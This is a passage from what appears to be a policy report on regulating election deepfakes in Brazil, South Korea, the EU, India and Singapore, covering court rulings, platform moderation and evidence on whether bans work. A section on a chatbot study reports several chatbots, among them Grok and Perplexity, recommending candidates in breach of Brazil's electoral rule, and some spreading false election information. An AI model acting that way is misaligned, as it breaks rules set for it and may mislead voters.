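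The TSE's September definition strengthened the argument that Dona Maria was a deepfake, but it didn't settle whether her videos were electoral propaganda. The court does not appear to have ruled on Dona Maria before the October vote, which came more than five months after the parties complained.

The March 2026 resolution offers another route. Artigo 19 (2026), a freedom of expression group, discusses a provision on removing the accounts of non-existent people if they are used for crimes or could otherwise unbalance an election. A judge applying that provision would have to decide how much influence is enough to unbalance a national election, but would not need to define a deepfake.

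Removing the profile would not stop people from making similar characters, since Santos's course includes a prompt for doing so. Large pro-Lula pages have already made their own Dona Maria, who says she was deceived by Bolsonaro. This version has been much less popular, with about 2,000 likes on its most-liked video by mid-May.

### Material that goes up early

Dona Maria had a large audience months before the official campaign began. A rule that starts on a fixed date doesn't affect the followers an account already has, even if it applies to everything the account posts afterwards.

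The convention video of Jair Bolsonaro went unpunished partly because the party showed it before the formal campaign. According to Terra, the three dissenters, including Aranha, argued that even if the video was lawful inside the hall, broadcasting it live on social media was not. Their view would close a large gap, because otherwise a party could show a deepfake at an internal event and broadcast the event to the public.

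People can avoid South Korea's 90-day ban by posting material before it begins. The country has partly dealt with this by requiring labels outside the ban period and punishing deepfake falsehoods all year. A longer ban would catch more early material, but it would also forbid harmless videos for longer, and people could still post the day before it began.

### Private groups

On 18 June 2026 the TSE unanimously upheld the acquittal of two voters who had faced a fine for negative propaganda against the woman elected mayor of Várzea Grande in 2024. The lower court had reasoned that sending a message to a private group, even a large one, is not by itself negative electoral propaganda, according to TSE's *Informativo de Jurisprudência* (2026).

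The decision is sensible for ordinary political talk, since few people would want a court to fine someone for criticising a mayor among friends. It leaves some room for action against deepfakes, because "not by itself" implies that other facts could change the result, and because the case concerned negative propaganda rather than Article 9-C.

A video can reach a large audience without leaving private groups. If people forward it to 100 groups, each with 300 different members, it can reach 30,000 people, which is about the number of views the fake Connolly bulletin got on Facebook. A complainant who belongs to one of those groups can show only that 300 people received it.

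That would be a serious problem in a case where a politician could lose their seat. The same TSE bulletin describes a candidate who allegedly met a supposed computer expert twice to plan deepfakes linking an opponent to crimes. Nobody made the videos, so the court found no violation. It added that a finding of abuse of power requires solid proof of the conduct and a concrete effect on the contest. If a video circulates in private groups, the complainant may have the file but be unable to show that it affected the contest.

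South Korea's NEC has admitted it cannot see into closed KakaoTalk chats, although its rules apply there too, as the Andong case showed. Supporters in a group chat have little reason to report a fake that helps their candidate.

A duty on WhatsApp would not necessarily help. The app encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so its owner, Meta, can't search them for deepfakes. Without reading messages, WhatsApp can still limit how many chats a user forwards one to at once, but this slows true messages as much as false ones.

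### Distant accounts and new copies

*Challenges of Electoral Justice in Accountability for Manipulated Electoral Propaganda* (Silva, 2025) reports that fake profiles using AI to make and spread false information about candidates proliferated in Brazil's 2024 elections. If the owner of such a profile lives abroad, a fine may be impossible to collect even after a court identifies them. The authority then has to rely on the platform, which may also be abroad.

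Brazil's courts have an unusually strong sanction for platforms that refuse to comply, which is to suspend them. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended X nationwide after the company ignored court orders, some of them about accounts accused of spreading disinformation. A company with millions of Brazilian users has a lot to lose from a suspension, but it also silences lawful users, and it is hard to imagine a court ordering one over a single video. South Korea's NEC has no comparable power and can only ask for deletion.

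Even a platform that complies may have to deal with the same material again. On 21 October, Nunes Marques suspended 20 posts about Lula and barred Flávio Bolsonaro and three federal deputies from posting them again, Agência Brasil reported. The complaint had listed 32 profiles with 1.4 million followers and 23,800 posts. The 20 suspended posts were less than 0.1% of that total, though most of the others were presumably lawful or unrelated to the complaint.

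The order binds the four politicians but not anyone else who saved one of the videos. Automatic blocking would also cover copies posted by other people, but Mendonça had refused to order it in the football case because it might block news reports. The choice is between having a judge review each new copy, which is slow, and having software block copies regardless of why someone posted them.

### What Meta did when the rules tightened

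Platforms have some advantages over an election authority because they can see every public post on their services, recognise copies and act without waiting for a judge. Brazil's 2026 rules make platforms liable for leaving banned deepfakes up, but Section 230 prevents American states from imposing such liability.

On 4 October, the day of the first round, Meta said it had removed posts by ministers and activists during the blackout because of the TSE's ban on AI images, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta diz que veto do TSE a imagem de IA derrubou posts* (2026). It advised users to check their pictures and videos with C2PA Verify, a tool that reads Content Credentials. This suggests Meta was relying at least partly on provenance data, which many anonymous fakes will have lost.

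Over the following week or so, Meta faced the opposite complaint. Agência Brasil reported that the TSE prohibited Meta from restricting the delivery of posts about Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. The Rio Times' *Meta Election Restrictions in Brazil, 22 Oct* (2026) describes accusations that the company had limited pro-Lula accounts, and the responses from prosecutors, courts and UN experts.

Meta had already made two contested decisions on one day in late September, when it briefly stopped Lula's campaign page from running political ads and took down an Instagram profile that had just published a viral video about scandals allegedly linked to Flávio Bolsonaro. It later reversed both, according to *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026). Neither decision is known to have involved AI, but they are relevant because a duty to remove deepfakes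 immediately gives Meta even less time to check content before removing it.

### Fifteen ads on Facebook

False material should be easiest for platforms to stop in advertising, because they review each ad before anyone sees it. Amnesty International (2026), which published its results in August, tested this in the months before Brazil's election by submitting 15 ads in Portuguese to Facebook. Fourteen contained disinformation, such as wrong voting instructions, allegations that candidates were rigging the election and calls for a military takeover. The other was neutral.

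Facebook accepted eight of the 14 false ads (57%). It held back the other six and the neutral ad because they seemed to be about politics and the account had not confirmed its owner's identity. It did not reject any ad for being false.

The results therefore reflect Facebook's ability to recognise political ads more than its ability to recognise lies. Facebook stopped five of the seven ads that portrayed opponents as criminals, traitors or illegitimate, but only one of the four that called for the military to take power. Its software may have been better at identifying the first group as political. If a verified advertiser had submitted the same ads, Facebook might have accepted none, some or all of the six false ones it stopped.

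The test has other limits. Fourteen ads are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and Amnesty wrote them itself instead of sampling real ones. It tested only one platform and submitted every ad from London, through an account without a verified identity. It cancelled the accepted ads before they ran, so nobody knows whether Facebook would have caught some of them later. Amnesty doesn't describe the ads as AI-made, so the experiment did not test whether Facebook can detect synthetic media.

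The result is still bad for Meta, because some of the claims, such as false voting instructions, could have been checked against official information without forensic work. Meta also didn't make the advertiser declare that the ads were political or say who was paying, although Brazilian law and its own policies require this. Meta did not answer the letter Amnesty sent it on 21 July.

### Chatbots that recommend candidates

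A duty on AI companies is easier to test. The March 2026 resolution forbids AI providers to let their systems rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, even if the user asks. The systems also may not give opinions or favour a candidate indirectly. Anyone can check compliance by asking a chatbot whom to vote for.

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro did this in *Boca de IA* (2026). Its researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and started a new conversation for every question. They asked who the candidates were, whom to vote for, and who was best for president, for governor of each of five states, and on crime, health and the economy. They ran the first round in March, before the TSE published the rule, and the second in May, about two months after.

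| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |
| Average without Meta AI | 77% | 74% |

ITS Rio stresses that chatbots ranked candidates more often after a TSE rule meant to stop them, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly. In March, Meta AI systematically refused election questions. Meta replaced the underlying model in early April, and by May the chatbot ranked candidates in every answer. ITS Rio's researchers think the new model may explain the change, and the TSE's rule seems unlikely to have caused it.

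The other changes are hard to interpret because the samples are tiny. Most of the percentages are multiples of one eleventh, so each chatbot probably gave 11 relevant answers, and a single answer moved its score by nine percentage points. Perplexity's fall from 100% to 91% could be chance. DeepSeek's fall from about eight answers to four looks more meaningful. In May the chatbot often declined to recommend anyone and sent users to official websites.

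Whether an answer breaks the rule also depends on what "ranking" means. No court had interpreted the word, so the researchers counted any ordering of candidates, on any basis. When they asked who the best presidential candidate was, Claude said it should not recommend one, then summarised the race with the poll leaders first. That may break the rule as the researchers read it, but a newspaper might describe the race the same way.

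Some answers would be hard to defend under any reading of the rules. When asked about crime, Grok gave a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence. When asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name. It cited his 82.5% chance of winning on a prediction market, a form of election betting that Brazil had banned in April.

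Other evidence also suggests that the companies did not fully comply. Chatbots were still answering questions about the best candidate in April, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that an August study by the campaign group Ekō found Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommending candidates and giving false information.

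The companies behind these chatbots are few and well known, so hidden makers can't explain this failure. Private chats can't explain it either, because the TSE could have asked each chatbot the same 11 questions every week, published the answers and said which ones broke the rule. Meta AI's behaviour in March shows that a chatbot can refuse election questions if its maker wants it to. It isn't clear that the TSE has penalised any of the companies.

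### The European Union

The EU places duties on advertisers, platforms and AI companies but has no general ban on election deepfakes. Its regulation on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. A political ad must carry a label and show who paid for it, how much they paid, which election it concerns and whether it targets particular groups. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to choose who sees an ad.

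Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU shortly before the rules took effect, saying the rules were too difficult to comply with. That removed the official way to pay for a false political ad on their services, but candidates, supporters and anonymous accounts could still post for free.

The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly's withdrawal appeared on Facebook as an ordinary post, 11 days after the regulation took effect. It shows that a deepfake can reach an audience without advertising. It doesn't show that deception has moved from ads to unpaid posts, because its maker might never have considered buying an ad. Testing that would require counts of false ads and false posts from before and after political ads were withdrawn, which nobody seems to have published. There is also no good evidence that withdrawing the ads reduced deception overall.

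It may have made deception harder to trace. A political ad on Facebook used to leave a public record of who had paid for it and roughly how many people had seen it, while an unpaid post leaves none. Dona Maria falls even further outside advertising rules, because Instagram was paying Santos.

The EU's AI Act adds two labelling duties for synthetic media. Companies that make generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, so it is too early to measure what that duty achieves.

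The disclosure duty doesn't apply to purely personal use, which exempts many ordinary supporters. Someone in Santos's position might count as a professional because he earns money from his videos. An authority would still have to find him, and the marks would help only if they survived until the video reached a platform that checked for them.

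## What do the bans do to lawful political speech?

Under South Korea's 90-day ban, a voter who posts a realistic AI video to help a candidate can commit a crime even if the video is labelled and accurate. The ban has no exemption for purely personal use, unlike the EU's disclosure duty for deepfakes.

Officials sometimes suppress lawful speech by misapplying a rule, as when a commission asks a site to delete a post that broke no law. But a ban can also forbid AI-generated material that would have been legal if somebody had filmed or drawn it. Better training would help officials make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't help someone whose harmless video is covered by the ban.

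### The constitutional complaint

On 1 October 2025 the digital-rights group Open Net Korea asked South Korea's Constitutional Court to strike down Article 82-8. Its main objection, set out in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), is that the article punishes people for using a technology, regardless of what they say with it. The ban covers true and false content, and both statements of fact and opinions, even if the content is labelled or the person shown agreed to it.

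Open Net gives several examples of speech the ban could catch. A candidate might use AI to present a policy or to make the weather look better in a campaign video. A satirist might use it to mock a politician's misconduct, and a voter who fears retaliation might campaign through an invented face and voice. Someone might also reconstruct a real event that nobody filmed.

The policy video is a strong example, because a candidate could legally show voters the same future bridge in a conventional animation. The reconstruction is a weaker example, because a realistic video of a politician taking a bribe could make voters think that a recording of the bribe exists, even if other evidence proves that he took it. An invented voter can also mislead people, as Dona Maria did in Brazil.

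Open Net also argues that South Korea didn't need the ban, because false statements about candidates were already a crime. Before parliament passed Article 82-8, the NEC had said that this offence covered deepfakes presenting false facts. The conviction over the fake TIME report supports the argument to some extent, since the court didn't need the 90-day ban to punish the video's maker, but the verdict came almost ten months after the complaint.

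The legislature's answer was the one Jang Dong-hyeok gave in 2023, that deceptive fakes are hard to define and easy to abuse. A video that makes a candidate look drunk or confused can mislead without making any claim that a prosecutor could disprove. Under a blanket ban, officials can ask for its deletion without first establishing what is true, which is an advantage in the last days of a campaign. But they still have to decide whether the video looks real, and the legislature's answer doesn't justify prosecuting a candidate for a labelled video of himself.

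Open Net overstates the case when it calls South Korea's ban unprecedented anywhere in the world, because Brazil's Article 9-C, read literally, already banned deepfakes even when they were labelled and the subject had consented. South Korea is harsher towards ordinary voters, however, because it threatens them with prison.

The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the complaint by early December 2026, 14 months after Open Net filed it. Two decisions on 26 November suggest that the judges are willing to strike down broad limits on political speech. In one, they found that an old ban on distributing election-related documents in the 180 days before a vote was excessive, as 장 (2026) reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. Like the deepfake ban, that rule prohibited a medium for a fixed period. But a leaflet can't be mistaken for a real recording, as a deepfake can, and the decision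 did not affect the current version of the rule, which applies for 120 days.

The other decision concerned a general ban on political activity by foreign residents. The court objected that the law did not define which activities it prohibited, according to Park (2026), in *Law banning foreigners' political activity ruled unconstitutional*. But it left the ban in force until parliament revises it, which it must do by 31 December 2028. If the judges treated Article 82-8 the same way, Open Net could win and the article could still apply to another election.

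### What the NEC told voters

On 11 April 2025, two months before the presidential election, NEC officials explained the ban to companies that run South Korean portals, discussion boards and chatbots. Voters had to be able to recognise a video as unreal intuitively, with common sense. A video broke the law if there was "even a slight possibility" that someone would mistake it for real, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. The industry's self-regulatory body promised to cooperate.

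That reading is much broader than the one police used a year later in South Gyeongsang, when they dropped the deepfake case because the videos were not difficult to distinguish from reality. Almost any AI video might fool somebody. If the NEC's monitors follow the April 2025 standard, they may have asked sites to delete many posts that the police, who are supposed to apply the same wording of the law, would not consider illegal.

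Later that month the NEC warned voters directly. 김 lists two examples of posts that could count as illegal campaigning. In one, a voter makes an AI voice recording or image of a candidate and posts it with a message of support. In the other, a voter makes a deepfake to draw attention to an issue about a candidate and adds that the candidate should lose. The voter doesn't have to say anything false in either example.

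The same voter could lawfully express the same support in an ordinary video, but posting a realistic AI-generated version during the 90 days is a crime. The NEC's guide to the June 2026 elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), says that people who are allowed to campaign may post videos for or against a candidate online at any time, unless the videos are advertisements. It also cites a 2011 Constitutional Court decision that ordinary voters' political expression on the internet deserves active encouragement.

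This helps explain why supporters complain when the NEC interferes with posts they made "simply" as fans. Some may have a legal argument, because the guide says that a simple statement of opinion about an election is not campaigning. An AI picture of a candidate with no appeal for votes might therefore fall outside the ban. The NEC's first example avoids this problem because it includes a message of support, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a flattering picture with no caption.

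### The Supreme Court's ruling on deletion requests

The Supreme Court's December 2025 ruling against the Daejeon election commission concerned three posts from 2020, none of them deepfakes. They appeared on Womad, a website where members often insult men. The commission based its request on Article 110(2) of the election law, which forbids publicly insulting a sex or a region for campaigning purposes and in connection with a party or candidate. Both lower courts found the request lawful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Womad Posts Disparaging Men Before Election*.

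The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 대법원's *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), based on what each post was about. One post urged people to vote against left-wing parties, which the judges accepted was campaigning, but its sexual insults were aimed at members of the website and people in some videos, not at the parties or candidates. Another attacked journalists for singling out two female candidates. They belonged to different parties, so the judges saw no objective sign that the writer was trying to get either elected. The third condemned a man who had thrown a stone at someone helping a candidate campaign. The judges regarded it as anger about a crime.

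Under the ruling, an act counts as campaigning only if it is active and planned, and other people can recognise objectively that its purpose is to elect or defeat a particular candidate. An insult falls under Article 110(2) only if its content also relates directly to a party or candidate and is capable of affecting that candidate's election. If an insult is ambiguous or newly coined, the authorities must first work out what it means in context.

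Only the first of these tests clearly matters for deepfakes, because Article 82-8 also requires a campaigning purpose. That test could protect an AI video that mocks a newspaper's election coverage, or perhaps the picture of the man in the market, which contained no appeal to vote for anyone. The judges took the test from an earlier criminal case, and the NEC's guide quotes a similar one. The ruling adds an example of judges applying it strictly to a deletion request, which suggests that a commission can't use a looser definition of campaigning than a prosecutor would.

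The case also confirms that website operators can challenge these requests in court. The Supreme Court of Korea lists the case in English as "Revocation of Disposition of Request for Deletion of Information". A disposition is an official act that a court can cancel, so the commission can't avoid court review by calling its demand a request.

Open Net Korea's *Victory for Free Speech* (2026) welcomes the ruling for holding the NEC to a stricter legal standard, while noting that the deepfake restrictions remain. That reading is fair for posts containing insults, but the ruling affects deepfakes indirectly. The Supreme Court did not consider whether Article 82-8 is constitutional or how realistic a video has to be, and it did not require the NEC to consult a judge before contacting a site.

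It also did nothing to shorten such cases, which take years. Open Net Korea (2020) found through freedom-of-information requests that sites deleted 54,716 posts at election commissions' request during the 2020 campaign. This case concerned three of them. A company that receives hundreds of deletion requests has little reason to spend five years defending one customer's post, especially when the election is long over.

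The NEC could estimate its error rate fairly cheaply by having independent lawyers review a random sample of 300 of its 10,510 deepfake requests from 2025. If they found that 15 of the posts were lawful, the estimated error rate would be 5%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly 260 to 790 wrongly targeted posts. No such review appears to exist, so the actual number could be far lower or higher.

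### Chucky and the Brazilian rules

São Paulo's regional electoral court ordered the removal of an AI-generated video showing the state's governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, as Chucky, the killer doll from the horror films. Emídio de Souza, a politician from Lula's Workers' Party, and others connected with the party had posted it. The court considered it negative electoral propaganda and a misuse of AI that harmed the governor's reputation, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Political Attack Video*, an AI-generated summary.

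The video is unlikely to have made anyone think the governor was a doll. The better reason for removing it is that it lacked a proper disclosure, which Article 9-B requires even for obvious cartoons. On that reasoning, a label would have made it lawful under the AI rules. Justice Mendonça gave Lindbergh Farias the option of labeling his football video, but the OECD's summary does not mention a similar offer to de Souza.

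Damage to the governor's reputation is a much more worrying reason. Political cartoons are supposed to make politicians look bad, and a newspaper cartoonist could have drawn the same doll. The video would probably not be a deepfake under the TSE's September 2026 definition, since it could not pass for a genuine recording. A court could still order its removal because of the missing label or under the general rules on negative campaigning.

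Even a labelled AI depiction of Chucky would be illegal during Brazil's 2026 blackout window. Since 2024 Brazil had banned paid promotion of online campaign material from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, but the 2026 window also applies to ordinary voters who have spent nothing. Boselli and colleagues thought the court probably wanted to exclude all AI-generated campaign material as a precaution, including lawful and labelled content, but they found the wording unclear.

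One practical reason to include cartoons in the ban is that a platform with a few hours to act doesn't have to decide whether a video is realistic. But this also means nobody can post a new AI cartoon of a candidate for about four days around each round of voting, when many people are following the campaign most closely. Hand-drawn cartoons are still allowed.

The rule that lets a judge reverse the burden of proof could cause trouble for much longer. Boselli and colleagues point out that simple edits on a phone or laptop leave no reliable record of whether someone used AI, and neither do many popular AI tools. They also consider detectors too unreliable to settle the question alone. The judge has to give reasons for reversing the burden, which offers some protection. But a satirist would then have to prove that the information in a video is true, which isn't possible when the video is a joke.

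The rule on copies could also lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The resolution makes a platform liable if it knows that the electoral courts have ordered a post's removal and fails to take down other posts that reproduce it "in whole or in part", even without a new order for each copy. This is useful against people who keep uploading the same fake. But a news report that shows ten seconds of the fake to debunk it also reproduces part of it, so a cautious platform might delete the report too.

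Under the new rules, a platform must tell some users why it removed their post and let them appeal. These users can also ask a court to restore the post if they show that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues call this a step forward but say it is too limited, because it applies only to certain kinds of paid promotion. If a platform removes a voter's unpaid cartoon, the voter may get neither an explanation nor an appeal under these provisions.

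### Two Indian videos

Two disputes began in India within a week of each other in September 2025. On 10 September, the Bihar branch of the Congress party posted an AI video in which Narendra Modi's late mother appeared to him in a dream and scolded him for using her to win votes. The BJP called it an insult to her and to all mothers, and Congress said there was nothing disrespectful about a mother correcting her son. Delhi police opened a case on 13 September, and on 17 September the Patna High Court ordered the video removed from social media.

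On 15 September the BJP's Assam branch posted an AI-generated video purporting to show the state without the BJP in power, with Muslims taking over public places and land. Congress complained to the police within days. On 7 October the Supreme Court asked for responses to a petition to remove the video. The BJP branch itself deleted the video.

A court issued an order within a week over the video that mocked the prime minister, while after three weeks another court had only requested responses over the video that attacked a religious minority. This difference looks bad, particularly because the second video seems more likely to cause real harm. But a petition about one woman's dignity may be easier to decide quickly than one about a whole community, and the cases were in different courts. Two cases aren't enough to show how much of the difference came from politics.

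Neither case shows much about how the ECI enforces its rules, because the formal election period had not started in either state and the orders and complaints went through the police and the ordinary courts. Neither dispute was really about deception, since viewers knew that Modi's mother had died in 2022 and the Assam video was openly a prediction.

### Do authorities remove satire more than other material?

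Authorities have removed satire, or material its makers considered satirical. Brazilian courts ordered the removal of the Chucky video, the football match and, in Gravataí, the picture of candidates as clowns. South Korea's NEC filed a complaint over images of candidates in prison cells. But these cases don't show that satire is more likely to be removed than other AI material.

Removals can look excessive when many of them involve satire, even if authorities remove satire at a lower rate than other material. Suppose that 1,000 AI videos circulate during a campaign, 700 of them satirical, and that authorities remove 30 satirical videos and 30 others. Half of the removals involve satire, but authorities have removed only about 4% of the satirical videos, compared with 10% of the others. Satire could easily make up most of the AI material in a real campaign, as it did in the material that Santano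 and the Getulio Vargas researchers saw in Brazil in 2024.

Neither study compares removal rates for satire and other material, so the claim remains unproven. Publicity makes it harder to judge, because satire will tend to be overrepresented among well-known removals even if officials treat it leniently. Newspapers report the arguments that follow a court order against a cartoon, but few people defend a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn.

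### Does enforcement favour incumbents?

This claim is easier to test with known cases, because it is usually clear whether a video helped or hurt the person or party in office.

| AI material | Effect on those in office | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Video of Modi's mother, India | Hurt | Court ordered removal within a week |
| Chucky video, São Paulo | Hurt | Court ordered removal |
| Posts about Lula, October 2026 | Hurt | TSE suspended 20 posts |
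| Dona Maria, Brazil | Hurt | No known ruling before the vote |
| Football video, Brazil | Helped | TSE ordered removal |
| Song in Andong, South Korea | Helped | Election commission fined two people |
| BJP recordings, Maharashtra | Helped | No known action after 14 months |
| BJP video, Assam | Helped | No known removal order; party deleted it |

Authorities acted against three of the four items that hurt incumbents and two of the four that helped them. This one-case difference comes entirely from India. In Brazil and South Korea, authorities acted against two of the three items that hurt incumbents and both of the items that helped them.

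In India there is more reason to suspect that enforcement favors the governing party. Police also opened cases in Delhi and Kerala over AI videos of Modi, although opposition parties seem to have escaped penalties for missing labels, as the BJP did. Part of the pattern may depend on who complains. A governing party has more lawyers, and the police may respond faster to an insult to a prime minister than to a missing label.

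These eight cases are a small, unrepresentative sample. Brazil could provide a much better test because its courts publish their decisions. Researchers could take the 403 deepfake decisions that IDP and Jusbrasil identified, record whether the complainant or the target held office, and compare success rates for videos with similar realism and labelling. This comparison would still miss complaints that never reached a judge.

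A ban could also help incumbents even if authorities enforce it impartially. Well-known politicians get news coverage anyway, while a newcomer might rely on AI to make a cheap video that looks professional. There doesn't seem to be any evidence on whether newcomers have lost votes as a result.

### Speech that nobody posts

A voter's decision not to post a video leaves no record, unlike a court order or a deletion request. Open Net's complaint describes kinds of speech that the Korean ban could prevent, but it doesn't identify people who kept quiet because of the ban. The number of deletion requests doesn't show how many did, either. If everyone obeyed the ban, there would be no requests, even though the loss of lawful speech would be at its largest.

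The bans probably lead some people to censor themselves. A supporter who reads that a post could lead to prison has little reason to risk finding out what "difficult to distinguish from reality" covers. The NEC's April 2025 warning may have discouraged people even from posting pictures the ban did not cover, such as Studio Ghibli-style portraits.

In South Korea, for example, researchers could compare the number of labelled AI videos supporting candidates in the weeks before and after the blackout window began on 5 March 2026. They could use ordinary campaign videos to account for growing interest in the election. A sharp fall in the AI videos alone would suggest that the ban had discouraged people from posting them, provided the researchers also counted posts that platforms had deleted. However, some people might have posted early to beat the deadline or moved to private chats.

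Researchers would also have to separate the harmless videos that went unposted from the deceptive ones. A ban is meant to discourage a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, so only the loss of harmless videos, such as a labelled one about a new bus route, counts against it. A survey could ask supporters what they had decided not to post and why, but people who had planned to deceive voters would be unlikely to say so.

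## Is there evidence that bans reduce deception?

If a ban discourages deceptive videos as well as harmless ones, that benefit leaves no record either. A ban that works could produce few deletion requests because people obey it, or many because officials find most of what people post, and a ban that everyone ignores could also produce few or many. Enforcement totals are often the only figures an authority publishes, but they can't show whether a ban reduces deception.

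### Why the totals rose

South Korea's National Election Commission made 388 deletion requests over deepfakes in 2024 and 10,510 in 2025, 27 times as many. The number of requests depends on how many fakes circulate, what share staff find, and how broadly they read the law. If all three factors had tripled, requests would have risen 27-fold while the number of fakes had only tripled.

There is some reason to think each of them rose. AI generators became cheaper and better between the two elections. The NEC also set up a large monitoring operation for the 2025 election and read the law very broadly. And unlike the earlier election, the 2025 one was a presidential race, which concentrates the country's attention on a few candidates.

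A longer campaign is a less likely explanation, because 2025 was a snap election. According to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 3 June 2025*, the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon on 4 April, 60 days before the vote. Manipulated images falsely linking Lee Jae-myung to communism still circulated during those weeks, so the ban didn't stop everything, but nobody knows how many more would have circulated without it.

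Brazil's 356% rise in court decisions on deepfakes is just as hard to interpret. A decision requires a complaint, and parties may complain more once they see that complaints succeed. The TSE also widened its rules in March 2026.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs a count of deceptive material that doesn't depend on enforcement, and a similar place or period without the ban for comparison. Suppose researchers sample political posts in two similar countries before and after one of them adopts a ban. Deceptive AI posts in the sample rise from 100 to 300 in the country with the ban, and from 100 to 400 in the other. If nothing else changed differently in the two countries, the ban may have prevented about 100 posts, a quarter of what would otherwise have appeared. Officials who looked only at the first country might conclude that the ban had failed, because deceptive posts tripled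 there.

The United States looks like a good place to test whether bans reduce deception. Only some states regulate political deepfakes, and federal judges have struck down the laws in California and Hawaii. Researchers could compare how AI ads changed in those two states after the rulings with how they changed in states whose laws stayed the same, but no one seems to have published such a study.

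Comparing deception in states with and without bans could be misleading, because a video posted in a state without a ban can reach voters in a state with one, and legislators may pass a ban because deepfakes are already common in their state. Television ads would be easier to study than social media posts, because campaigns buy them for particular areas.

ITS Rio's chatbot study is the closest thing to a proper before-and-after test in Brazil, and it didn't depend on anyone enforcing the rule. But it had no comparison country, so it couldn't separate the rule's effect from other changes, such as Meta AI's new model.

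### Counting fakes without the authorities

The best independent figures on Brazil come from the fact-checking agency Lupa, which recorded 39 cases of AI-made false content in 2024 and 159 in 2025, the 308% increase mentioned earlier. According to Agência Brasil, these cases made up 4.6% of everything Lupa checked in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Lupa must therefore have done about 850 checks in 2024 and 640 in 2025, so the increase didn't come from doing more checks.

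Many of the 2024 cases were scams, such as fake celebrities advertising fraudulent websites, which an election rule isn't meant to stop. The share of AI content with an ideological slant rose from about 33% in 2024 to almost 45% in 2025. That works out to a more than fivefold increase in political items, from about 13 to 70.

These numbers count only what Lupa chose to check, and its staff may have become more interested in AI or better at recognising it. They also can't be used to tell whether the ban worked. The low figure comes from 2024, which had municipal elections and a new ban, and the high one from 2025, which had no regular elections. The ban may have held people back in 2024, but the arrival of better video generators in 2025 could also explain the increase.

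The growth extended beyond Brazil. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a second Lupa study, published in April 2026 and based on 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages. According to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *AI-Generated Disinformation Threatens Democracies, Study Finds* (2026), 81.2% of the AI cases in the study dated from the previous two years. Any effect of Brazil's ban would have to be measured against that worldwide rise.

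One academic study covers Brazilian elections before and after the ban. *Desinformação eleitoral no Brasil* (Silva, Bueno and Reis, 2026) mapped the falsehoods that the fact-checking site Fato ou Boato examined in 2022 and 2024, and found that stories about electoral fraud persisted. This suggests that a popular false story can survive a ban on one way of telling it. The evidence is limited, though, because Fato ou Boato belongs to the electoral courts, which enforce the ban, and because the 2022 election was national while the 2024 one was municipal.

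The widest international count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025), a scientific body based in Switzerland. The panel searched media reports for political uses of generative AI in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and found incidents in 80% of them. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, foreign actors 20% and other sources 9%, and 46% had no known source. The panel classed 69% of the incidents as having played a harmful role.

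CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* wrongly describes all 215 incidents in the panel's database as deepfake disinformation, because the panel also counted harmless uses and voter targeting. If 69% of the incidents were harmful, the database contains about 148 harmful ones, or three per country.

The true number of fakes must have been far higher. The NEC alone requested 388 deletions in South Korea's 2024 election. Even if half of those requests were mistaken, the remaining deepfakes in that one country would outnumber the harmful incidents the panel found in 50. The panel counted incidents that journalists reported, and a single incident can involve many posts. For example, when dozens of AI videos of Singaporean politicians appeared in April 2025, the OECD's incident monitor covered them in one entry, *Surge in AI-generated Political Videos Ahead of Singapore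 Elections* (2025).

Comparing countries with and without bans in a database built from news reports would mostly show differences in news coverage. A ban could even raise a country's count, because journalists report on complaints and court orders. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026), which combines data from two tracking projects on the 2024 elections, has the same problem. The paper helps sort the ways people used AI, from informing voters to impersonating politicians, but it covers only uses that came to public attention.

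Election observers could do better by following a fixed sample of accounts throughout a campaign. NDI's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (2026) is a guide for citizen groups that want to monitor generative AI in a similar way, although it notes that the groups' funding is declining. Before the UK's May 2026 elections, the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) used SynthID, a program that reads Google's hidden watermarks, to check images that candidates had shared. This check is cheap and consistent, but it finds only images that carry the watermark.

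### Singapore's 2025 election

Singapore's parliament passed a deepfake ban in October 2024, ahead of the general election on 3 May 2025. The ban covered publishing, boosting, sharing and reposting from 15 April, when the government formally called the election, until polls closed, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025).

The ban covers only online election advertising that is digitally generated or manipulated, looks realistic, and shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. It applies whether or not the fake flatters the candidate, and it includes fakes made without AI. It excludes obvious satire and private messages. The digital development minister explained in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (Teo, 2024) that labelling a fake does not exempt it, because people may not notice the label or may remove it before reposting.

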